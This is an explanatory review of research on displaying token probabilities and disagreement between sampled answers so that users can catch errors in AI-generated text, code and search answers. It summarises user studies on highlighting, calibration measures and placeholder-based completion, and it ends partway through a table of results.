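# Showing Users Token Probabilities and Disagreement Between Sampled Answers to Help Them Spot AI Errors

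## Why fluent AI text hides its errors, and which signals can mark them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI search tools run on such models. Their answers are mostly right, but the wrong ones are written just as fluently, so the wording gives a reader who doesn't already know the subject little help in spotting errors.

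Signals from the model's computation could warn users of errors. A developer can record how probable each word was when the model produced it, or ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Several groups have built displays of these signals, for instance by colouring improbable words or placing conflicting answers side by side. To be useful, such a display needs a signal that correlates with actual errors, and it must also help people catch more errors than they would without it, which the correlation alone doesn't guarantee.

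Anything a reader can perceive that makes an error easier to notice is an error cue. Ordinary conversation supplies plenty of them.

### How people notice that a speaker is unsure

Someone who is unsure of an answer tends to take longer over it, say "um", let their voice rise at the end or add "I think". To test whether listeners notice these cues, Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and asked others to judge whether each speaker knew the answer. Rising intonation and long delays both lowered the listeners' ratings. When the recordings were edited so that the reply came after either one second or five, listeners rated the quick answers higher. They also rated answers lower after a pause containing "um" or "uh" than after a silent pause. But when the speaker gave no answer, a long delay made listeners think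 the speaker probably did know.

A speaker's hesitations help a listener only if they mark what is actually uncertain. In *Trouble in Mind*, Barr had twelve people learn invented colour categories from recordings of a supposed expert. Learners needed an average of 1.4 rounds of study when the expert sounded unsure about the colours that really were borderline, and 1.9 when the uncertainty was misplaced. The data are preliminary, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance. Highlighting doubtful words in AI text relies on the same effect.

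People seem to judge their own answers by something close to a vote. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposed that a person facing a question with two possible answers calls up a handful of considerations, perhaps seven, chooses the answer most of them favour, and feels confident to the degree that they agree. On this account, confidence is a forecast of whether the same person would give the same answer again. In one data set, 41 people answered 105 general-knowledge questions twice. They repeated 74% of the answers they had been less sure of and 95% of those they had been surer of. But on questions that most people get wrong, many of which Koriat had deliberately included, people were more confident when wrong than when right, so consistency is a sign of accuracy only where the consistent answer is usually correct.

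A listener who can't see the reasoning behind someone's answer can still ask twice and compare the answers. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (2015), Krix, Sauerland and colleagues had 84 police students watch a short film of a theft and describe it soon afterwards and again a week later. Details that appeared in both accounts were 92% accurate. Where the second account contradicted the first, the newer version was right only 40% of the time. Details that first appeared in the second account were 86% accurate, but the 81 experienced detectives who estimated this figure put it at 29% on average, barely above their 25% estimate for contradictions.

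So contradictions are a good sign of error, unlike additions. This matters for software that compares two answers from a model, because the second will often just add information. Witnesses who contradicted themselves more also tended to be somewhat less accurate in the rest of their statements (a correlation of −0.32). *That's not what you said the first time*, which reports two list-recall experiments, likewise found that people with more inconsistencies were less accurate even on the items they repeated.

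### What a single answer leaves out

A chatbot's written reply has no voice, and the speed at which its words appear depends mostly on the hardware. The reply could still include hedges, but models use few of them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), in its review of earlier findings, describes models as favouring decisiveness over hedging, and cites an experiment in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, still rate current models as poor at conveying their uncertainty in words, though they expect training to improve this.

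The reader also sees only one answer, and can't tell whether a second or third would contradict it unless someone generates them.

The cues that remain can mislead. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers with explanations from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

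### How a model picks each word

The unit a model works in is the token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes the text so far, including the question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the developer sets. The software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The token probability is the probability the model assigned to the sampled token. Software usually reports this probability as its logarithm, called the logprob.

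Suppose a user asks a rather weak model, "What is the capital of Australia?" The table shows invented scores for three cities. We assume that each city is a single token and that the model chooses only among these three.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 88% | 69% | 53% |
| Sydney | 2.0 | 12% | 25% | 32% |
| Melbourne | 0.5 | under 1% | 6% | 15% |

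Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' scores, so the top token is chosen more often. Raising it does the opposite. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top token instead of sampling, so the answer is the same on nearly every run. Rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token ranks first when two scores are almost equal.

At temperature 1, this model will answer "Sydney" about one time in four. To the user, that answer looks and sounds the same as it would if the model had given it a probability of 99%, because the software discards the probability when it prints the word.

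Longer answers vary more from run to run because each token drawn affects the model's scores for the tokens that follow. A different word early in an answer can change the rest of it.

### Two signals from one question

Token probability takes less computation to obtain than sampling several answers, because the model has already calculated it. In the example, "Canberra" has a token probability of 69% and a logprob of −0.37, and "Sydney" has 25% and −1.37. A display that coloured every token below 30% would mark "Sydney" but not "Canberra".

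Measuring disagreement between sampled answers takes more work, because the software has to ask the model the same question several times. For example, it might ask ten times at temperature 1 and get "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. A simple score is the share of the most common answer, here 0.7. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) used this measure in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, with ten samples per question. The method fails at temperature zero, because the model gives the same answer every time, whatever probabilities it assigned.

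For a one-word answer, the two signals estimate the same thing. The 0.7 counted from sampled answers approximates the 69% that the token probability gives exactly. The signals differ in longer text. An answer that names Canberra may open with "The capital", "It's" or "Australia's", and each opening gets only a modest probability although all of them lead to the same claim. A display that colours improbable tokens may then mark a harmless choice of phrase. It may also miss parts of an error, because once "Sydney" is in the text, the words that elaborate on the mistake can each be highly probable given what came before.

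Sampling avoids the first of these problems if the software compares the answers' claims rather than their wording. That comparison is hard. One way to do it is semantic entropy, a score computed after grouping answers with the same meaning.

Token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers measure how strongly a model favours one output, not whether that output is true, much as the confidence of Koriat's subjects predicted whether they would repeat their answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, although the question has no right answer. If the invented scores for Canberra and Sydney were swapped, both signals would point to the wrong city. How useful they are therefore depends on how often the outputs a model strongly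 favours are true, which is an empirical question.

### Measuring whether a signal marks errors

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. With perfect calibration, 80% of the claims given an 80% probability are true. Researchers usually score calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps. The average is weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a perfect score is zero.

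Terranova and colleagues compared confidence signals in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to produce a letter, token probability was the best calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy. Agreement among samples came next, and a percentage the model wrote beside its answer came last. When they removed the answer options and let a few of the models reply freely, the gap for average token probability was 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for hedges in the model's own wording. They attribute this to token probability tracking the fluency of the text. The free-text models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, small by present standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But the explanation fits how the probabilities are produced, and most of what people read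 from chatbots is free text.

Good calibration is also not enough for highlighting errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors because it never varies.

A highlighter needs wrong items to score as more uncertain than right ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked wrong item scores as more uncertain than a randomly picked right one. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

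A confidence signal can become less well calibrated while getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, generally had this effect on both token probability and sampling agreement. For highlighting, this is better than the reverse, because a designer can adjust the cut-off but can't fix a signal that ranks answers poorly.

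Yona and colleagues collected published results on factual questions and found that the AUROC of this ranking was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that refuses to answer when in doubt. With an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors to 5% meant also withholding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Highlighting doesn't withhold anything, but it marks some correct text as doubtful.

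### Few errors, many highlights

A highlight visually marks part of an answer as possibly wrong. It is a hit if that part is wrong and a false alarm if that part is right.

Suppose 10 words in a 500-word answer are wrong, and a highlighter marks 8 of them along with 10% of the 490 correct words. The reader sees 57 highlighted words, of which only 8, or 14%, are errors. The other 49 are false alarms, because even a fairly low error rate on the correct words produces many highlights when there are so many of them. The highlighter also misses two of the wrong words.

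Most highlights fall on correct words because errors are rare, and a sharper signal only partly fixes this. Scored as a simple on-off signal, with ties counting half, this highlighter has an AUROC of 0.85. That is the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report, though their range is for whole answers, which are wrong more often than single words are. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would still leave three in four highlights on correct words. For half of the highlights to be hits, the rate would have to fall to about 1.6%, or 8 words in 490. If the answer had 50 wrong words instead of 10, nearly half of the original highlighter's marks would be hits without any improvement to the signal, with 40 hits and 45 false alarms. A signal that is helpful on a weak model's output can therefore become a nuisance when a stronger model makes fewer errors.

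Lowering the cut-off for colouring catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long a check takes. Readers who learn that most highlights are false alarms may also stop checking them, an effect that AUROC does not measure.

### Measuring whether readers catch more errors

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well a model's token probabilities and human readers could separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence scores computed from the token probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who had only the model's explanation reached 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the text.

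In the study's multiple-choice experiments, people saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer of their own, which matched the AI's in 82% of cases. That figure combines sensible agreement with right answers and overreliance on wrong ones, but other figures in the study allow a rough split. The models were right about half the time overall, and 39% of the time when people gave a different answer. Out of every hundred AI answers, then, people rejected about 7 of the 50 right ones and 11 of the 50 wrong ones. This means they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, around 78% of the time compared with 86%.

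The split between right and wrong answers matters as much when judging a display. Suppose a new highlight lowers agreement from 82% to 70%. If all the lost agreement was with wrong answers, acceptance of wrong answers has dropped from 78% to 54% and the highlight is a success. If it was all with right answers, people are as overreliant as before and also reject more good advice. Readers can't tell which happened from an experiment that reports only overall agreement, or only how much people trust the system.

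Steyvers and colleagues also examined the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low scores and "I am sure" for high ones. They simulated this by showing people explanations in all the styles, then keeping only the responses where the style fit the score. People's estimates of whether the AI was right improved in both calibration and AUROC, but their own final answers got no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. Across these experiments, when people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

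## Highlighting unlikely tokens in code completions

Code is convenient for testing highlights because running a program shows whether it works. Many programmers use code completion tools, which suggest the next few lines for the programmer to keep, edit or reject. OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, already had an option to colour tokens by their probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested whether such colouring helps programmers. They knew of no earlier study of this question.

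### Two ways to choose what to highlight

Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each worked on three short Python problems, starting each from a flawed solution by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to change when repairing that solution. The researchers randomised the order of the problems and which problem had which display. Programmers had ten minutes per problem and could run unit tests, which automatically check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input.

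The edit-based highlights needed data that Codex couldn't supply. Before the main study, nine other programmers repaired the solutions, with six working on each problem, while the researchers logged which tokens each person altered, deleted or disabled. The researchers then highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this an edit model, but it only counts edits, so it can't score code that six people haven't already repaired.

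For a fair comparison, both displays highlighted about the same amount of text. The edit model highlighted 203 characters across the three solutions, and highlighting every token with a probability below 0.694 covered 205. That cut-off is high enough that a token can be twice as likely as all its alternatives combined and still be highlighted. The correct answer "Canberra" in the earlier example, at 69%, would just qualify. Most of the edit highlights fell in the worst of the three solutions, while the probability highlights appeared throughout. One participant remembered a probability highlight every two or three lines and had ignored them all as noise.

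### What the programmers did

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per problem | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by people who saw no highlights | – | 77% | 54% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

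People finished about a minute sooner with edit highlights than with probability highlights, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Edit highlights also saved about 40 seconds compared with no highlights, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). Probability highlights had no measurable effect on speed. The differences in unit tests passed may well be due to chance (p = 0.145), although the three displays ranked in the same order on every problem.

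The ten-minute limit makes both measures harder to interpret. Participants ran out of time in 70% of attempts both without highlights and with probability highlights, but in only 44% of attempts with edit highlights, so the averages probably understate how much time the edit highlights saved. Many of the failed tests also came from people who ran out of time. On two of the three problems, everyone who finished within the limit passed every test.

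When participants saw no highlights, they changed 21% of all tokens, 23% of the tokens to which Codex assigned a low probability, and 46% of the tokens the edit model selected. So on these problems, a low token probability was almost no guide to which tokens needed changing.

People changed 65% of the edit model's tokens when they were highlighted, up from 46% without highlighting. For the unlikely tokens, the share rose only from 23% to 26%. Highlighting alone evidently doesn't make programmers edit. They seem to look at the marked spot and edit only if they find something worth changing, so false alarms may lead to few unnecessary edits, though programmers still have to check each one.

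Participants rated even the edit highlights only neutral for usefulness. They complained that they didn't know what to do about a highlight. One couldn't tell whether to delete the marked token, add something to it or rewrite the line. Of the 30 participants, 13 ranked the tool with edit highlights first among the three, but the rankings seem to have depended mostly on how good the underlying code was.

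### Why the unlikely tokens were mostly right

One problem, Ugly Number, asks for a function that checks whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex answered this Python question largely in Ruby. It closed blocks of code with "end", as Ruby does and Python doesn't, and wrote "true" and "false" in lower case, which Python rejects. It also named the function "is_ugly" instead of the required "isUgly". The probability highlights missed all of these errors but marked the correctly used "def", the word that opens a function.

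The Canberra example had the same two problems. A solution can begin with "def", a comment or an import, so "def" had plausible alternatives even though it was correct. Once the text is in Ruby, "end" and lower-case "false" are the expected tokens.

The solution to Base 7, which converts a number to base 7, had one obvious fault, a stray "0" added to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0", while the probability highlights fell on "class", "if", "else" and "return", all correct. In the last problem, Most Common Word, the probability highlights marked a harmless comment and a correct line that set up a list, but not a wrongly capitalised "List". They did mark one real error, Codex's use of the function "fromkeys" as if it changed existing data. The edit model highlighted only "List" and "fromkeys", and fixing those two made the program work.

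Across the three solutions, the probability highlights tended to fall on the start of a new block or loop, on comparison operators such as "<=", and on newly introduced variable names. Several tokens are plausible at each of these points, which lowers the probability of any one of them. In code, these alternatives usually all work. A counter, for example, can be called "count", "total" or "n". A wrong token may have a high probability, in which case it would not be highlighted.

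### What the edit highlights leave open

Vasconcelos and colleagues built the edit model from repairs to the same solutions they tested it on, which gave it a large advantage. They describe this as a best case. The study therefore shows that well-placed highlights help programmers work faster, but it does not establish whether software can place them that well on new code.

An edit model also tends to miss the errors that people miss, because it learns from their edits. In Base 7, deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass every unit test, but it still failed in one special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted that version, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. They submitted it after an average of 6.8 minutes with edit highlights, 9.1 with probability highlights and 7.5 with none. With so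 few people, these differences may mean nothing, but several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct. Handling the special case also required adding code, and a highlight can't mark code that is missing.

The age of the model matters too. In 2022, Codex made mistakes that any Python programmer would spot, such as writing in the wrong language. Current models seldom make such mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to see, and logs of programmers' edits will contain fewer of them.

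### Predicting edits on new code

Tests can replace human labelers in identifying which parts of generated code are wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When a solution failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. The smallest repair that passed the tests determined which tokens and lines were labeled wrong. In one example, the only error was a comparison operator.

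Gros and Devanbu then measured how well several signals could pick out the wrong lines, scored here by AUROC.

| Signal | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Agreement with other sampled versions | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Asking a model to rate each line | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Trained classifier, small | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Trained classifier, larger | 0.78 | 0.83 |

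Token probability came last for both models. The classifiers came closest to a general edit model. They are small networks that estimate the chance that each part of the finished code will need a change, based on a language model's internal activations as it processes that code. They don't need access to the model that generated the code, so they also work for GPT-4o, whose activations OpenAI doesn't release.

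The classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of code. When Gros and Devanbu kept the problems from real GitHub projects out of the training data, the AUROC on those problems was between 0.57 and 0.66. Raw token probability scored 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for Qwen on the same problems, so the training helped very little. A company with logs from its own users could train on more suitable examples. Gros and Devanbu didn't show the scores to programmers, so the scores' effect on how many errors people catch is unknown.

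Comparing samples held up better on unfamiliar problems, but two programs can look different and do the same thing. *Code-MUE* (2026) therefore runs the sampled programs and compares their behaviour, which also works when a model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

Token-level signals also do poorly at predicting which whole programs will fail. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 signals on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best signal varied across combinations of model and test set, and its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.70. One task required comparing every pair of numbers in a list. The model was about equally confident in a program that did this and passed and in one that compared only neighbouring numbers and failed. Confidence was often high even in the least certain parts of failing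 programs. One would expect this when the plan is wrong but each line is an ordinary way to carry it out.

Some results are kinder to token-level uncertainty. *AdaDec* (2025) measures it by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The researchers fed correct programs to several models one token at a time. When entropy was higher, the correct next token tended to rank lower among the model's predictions. High entropy therefore marks places where a model is likely to depart from a given solution, but such departures are often harmless. The preceding text was also always correct in this test, so it did not cover errors that follow from earlier ones, as most did in the Ruby example.

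Researchers also disagree about which tokens carry the useful information. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that a few decisive, high-entropy tokens do, and it averages only the highest values because averaging over a whole program hides these tokens. But in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a classifier that used a model's internal activations to predict whether a program was correct did considerably better with low-entropy tokens than with high-entropy ones. The paper suggests this is because high-entropy tokens may be ambiguous but harmless choices, which fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues saw in their three solutions.

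New tools still display raw token uncertainty. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) maps this uncertainty onto the grammatical structure of the code, so users can see which statement or expression each uncertain token belongs to. This makes the display easier to read, but it does not make unlikely tokens a better indicator of errors.

### Confidence scores in a working code editor

If a model's confidence is too high or too low overall, software can rescale it. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw confidence into an estimated chance of success. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 24.8 million suggestions from Mellum, a completion model made by the code-editor company JetBrains. Raw confidence was the average logprob of a suggestion's tokens, and a suggestion counted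 as a success if the programmer accepted it. Programmers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

Rescaling improved calibration, cutting the average gap between confidence and acceptance from 0.30 to 0.09. But a score that always stays close to 26% would also have a small gap, like the earlier model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6. Koohestani and colleagues checked for this and found that the squared error of the rescaled confidence was 1.5% higher than that of a constant forecast of 26%. When they used a separate curve for each user, updated as that user accepted and rejected suggestions, the squared error was 2% lower than that of a constant forecast.

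The small gain isn't surprising, because adjusting the scores with a single rising curve keeps the suggestions in the same order and so can't correct a poor ranking. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, since programmers sometimes reject correct code because they had something else in mind, and accept wrong code that they fix later or never notice is wrong.

Koohestani and colleagues also asked how developers would want to see such a signal, in work presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. After sessions with three designers and interviews with five developers, they showed two mock-ups to 153 professional developers. Of those who chose, 51% preferred coloured lines in a panel of newly generated code, 37% preferred a coloured mark on an autocompletion, and 11% wanted neither. Both mock-ups received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. The programmers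 in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues had likewise preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting and hard to interpret. The mock-up survey collected opinions and did not test whether either design would help developers catch errors.

### Highlighting only the choices that matter

Most unlikely tokens are harmless choices. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a code completion tool that tries to filter these out. In early trials, highlighting by raw entropy coloured so much of the code that it overwhelmed people. The tool therefore uses a second, smaller model to estimate how much each of the code model's alternatives for a token would change the program. It then lowers the entropy score where the alternatives differ only in style and raises it where one of them would matter. The user can click on a highlight to see the alternatives,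 each with a short explanation.

Suppose the code model writes a line that scrambles a password with a fast method called SHA-256. The tool highlights the method's name and lists alternatives, including scrypt, with a note that scrypt better resists attackers who try many passwords. The highlight marks a decision that the programmer might want to make personally, rather than any particular uncertainty about whether the line would run.

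Eighteen people, most of them students, did two security-related tasks with this tool and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. Their code had an average of 2.7 vulnerabilities with the highlighting tool, 31% fewer than the 3.9 with the ordinary assistant. Participants deliberately fixed insecure suggestions 42 times, 30 of them with the highlighting tool. They also took longer over each suggestion before accepting it, 76 seconds compared with 36 for the ordinary assistant.

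This is better evidence that a tool can help people catch errors than the earlier study offered, because the number of vulnerabilities fell significantly. But the tool combined highlights with alternatives and explanations, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The explanations may well account for most of the improvement, since people in the earlier study had complained that they didn't know what to do about a highlight. Anaya González and colleagues also picked tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, so a highlight was much more likely to mark a real error than it would be in everyday programming.

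The tool also did not help users fix an error that they failed to recognise among the options. This flaw let a disguised link reach files outside a permitted folder. Nobody using the tool fixed it, although many chose an alternative that fixed a related one.

### Leaving a blank instead of a guess

A completion tool can also leave uncertain tokens blank for the programmer to fill in. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, studied 3 million suggestions from a completion tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In 61% of cases, programmers either edited the suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then typed something more than 80% similar. In these cases, most of the suggestion was apparently right and a few tokens were wrong. Their model therefore writes the parts it can predict and marks the doubtful spots with placeholders, which the programmer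 moves between with the tab key.

Whether a blank beats a guess depends on two costs. Call the effort of finding and correcting a wrong guess $C_w$ and the effort of filling a blank $C_b$. If the model's best token has probability $p$ of being what the programmer wants, a guess costs $(1-p)\,C_w$ on average, while a blank always costs $C_b$. The blank is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_b}{C_w}$$

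If filling in a blank takes a third of the effort of correcting a wrong guess, the tool should leave a blank whenever its most likely token has a probability below 67%. If filling in a blank takes two thirds of the effort, the cut-off falls to 33%.

Zhu and colleagues also derive an entropy cut-off, $\ln\frac{C_w}{C_w - C_b}$, above which a blank should always be better than a guess. But the derivation assumes that all the candidate tokens are equally likely, which they seldom are. With the same one-third cost ratio, the entropy cut-off is 0.41. The probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in the earlier example have an entropy of 0.77, so a blank should be better under this rule. Yet "Canberra" has a probability of 69%, above the 67% probability cut-off, so guessing is slightly better.

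Fixed cut-offs also failed in practice. Zhu and colleagues applied a range of entropy and probability cut-offs to the output of ordinary code models, and the badly placed blanks cancelled out the benefit of the good ones. They then trained models to place the blanks, using 10,000 examples in which a placeholder marked each place where a user's final code differed from the suggestion. This in effect builds an edit model into the code model.

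They tested the new model on 1.8 million live suggestions. Programmers spent an average of 2.3 seconds reading and editing each of its suggestions, compared with 3.3 seconds for a model that always guessed. The number of cursor movements and edits fell from 4.9 to 3.1, although the new model's suggestions were slightly longer.

The placeholders may not account for all of the improvement. In an offline test of one model, Zhu and colleagues scored how far its suggestions were from what users finally wrote, with 0 for identical text. The original model scored 60.8. Training on users' edits without placeholders lowered the score to 39.3, and the full method lowered it only to 36.4. The live result isolates the effect of placeholders only if the comparison model had similar training on user edits. It also measures effort, which can fall even if just as many mistakes remain in the finished program.

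Still, a blank has one clear advantage over a highlight because the programmer can't overlook it. However, it appears only where the model has learned to predict a likely error. Zhu and colleagues note that models often fill in wrong details with high certainty, and those guesses will look like any other code.

### When an agent writes the code

The user studies described here all involved suggestions short enough to read in full. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, which plan and carry out changes across several files on their own. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers who work with such agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code the agents produce. Since 51% also found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible, developers still need cues that help them find errors.

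But a highlighted token only helps someone who is reading that line. In the same survey, 63% said they check an agent's output against the requirements, and 53% concentrate on understanding the approach behind a change. A warning that a function probably fails its requirements would be more useful to them than a highlighted operator inside it.

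## Coloured highlights in search and document answers

A programmer can test a doubtful line of code by running it, but someone who asks a chatbot how long a car is must either believe the figure or look it up. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, studied how often people look further and whether colouring the figures makes them do so more often. The colours were based on token probabilities, like the highlights that had no measurable effect for programmers repairing Codex's solutions, but the result was very different.

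### Believing the first answer

In the first experiment, 90 people from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, they decided which of two SUVs had more cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine built on Bing, while 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without citing sources.

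The AI tool cut the average time per task from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four tasks, its users were about as accurate as people using ordinary search (95% and 92%). Spatharioti and colleagues had chosen the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. The model often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier car look smaller. On this task, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with only 47% of those using the AI tool.

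The search logs show that overreliance was complete. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, all 27 who got a wrong answer from it chose the wrong car, and the 24 who got right answers chose the right one. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again. Much depended on how people worded their question. Most of those who asked once and got the wrong figure had pasted in the whole task, while those who asked once and got the right one had tended to rewrite it. Afterwards, users of the AI tool and users of ordinary search rated their results equally reliable.

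### Red numbers and second questions

In the second experiment, all 120 participants had the AI tool, and only the colouring varied. The tool ran on GPT-3, an older model, because OpenAI didn't supply token probabilities for GPT-3.5. The software coloured only numbers. A number was red if its token probability was 50% or less, and one group also saw the remaining numbers in green. For a measurement such as 47.2, the software used the probability of "47", and for a ratio such as 0.248, it used the probability of the digits after the point. Schemes with more than two colours had worked less well in pilot tests.

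Everyone did two easy tasks and then the one with the 4Runner.

| On the hard task | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Questions asked, on average | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both colour schemes at least doubled accuracy, and neither improvement is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 for red only, p < 0.01 for red and green). With about 40 people in each group, the gap between 53% and 58% is too small to say which scheme is better. Average ratings of the tool's reliability were near 4 out of 5 in all three groups.

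Red highlighting helped because people who saw a red number often asked again, even though the colour didn't show them the right number. The clearest evidence comes from people whose first question asked for the whole comparison at once. All 19 such people without colours got the easy second task right and the hard one wrong, and only 2 asked a meaningful follow-up question in either task. With colours, 5 of 24 followed up on the easy task and 15 of 31 on the hard one. The extra checking was therefore mostly on the hard task, where it was needed, although about half of the people with colours still went with the first answer there. The checking took time. Both groups with colours were slower on the hard task than the group without, and people who saw red and green were also a little slower on the easy tasks.

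### Why the red numbers were so reliable

Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for the colours to be right. The software sent GPT-3 hidden instructions containing the cars' true measurements with every question except the first one in the hard task.

In effect, the colour showed whether the researchers had supplied the answer. When the correct figure is in the input, a model can copy it, and the copied number gets a high probability and turns green. When the figure was missing, GPT-3 had to produce one from what it had learned in training. Several numbers were then plausible, so the one it gave was often wrong and had a probability below 50%.

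The same arrangement made asking a second time more useful than it would normally be, because the true figures were back in the instructions by then. An ordinary model would answer the second question with the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. The tool also ran at temperature zero, so without the hidden figures, repeating a question word for word would have returned the same mistake.

The experiment shows that many people will act on a good cue when they also have an easy way to find the truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports a similar result. Its 81 participants failed to tell fluent fabrications from true text when they had no signal, but succeeded when they had a correct one.

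Whether raw token probabilities are such a cue depends on how often a model's wrong figures fall below the cut-off and its right ones above it, and the researchers had largely fixed both in advance. They acknowledge that token probabilities need not match correctness, and that training a model on human preferences can make the match worse. A highlighter could easily miss the original 4Runner mistake. The seats-up figure is a real measurement of that car, and a model that has learned to associate it with "cargo space" may give it a high probability, in which case the wrong number would be highlighted in green.

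Colouring only numbers was probably a good idea, whatever the source of the colours. There are few ways to write a measurement, so a low probability is more likely to reflect doubt about the fact than a choice of wording, which was the problem with highlighting "def" in code. But a ratio calculated from a wrong length can still be green, because the arithmetic is easy once the length is in the text.

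### Token probabilities without the hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) highlighted GPT-4o's advice by its token probabilities, without giving the model search results or documents. Their 400 crowdworkers answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. One group of about 100 saw tokens in pink if their logprob was below −0.5 (a probability under 61%) and in red if it was below −1 (under 37%). Participants could not ask the model follow-up questions.

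On the logic questions, half of the advice was right. The table covers the cases where it differed from the person's own first answer.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Unlikely tokens highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reminder to verify the answer | 71% | 44% |

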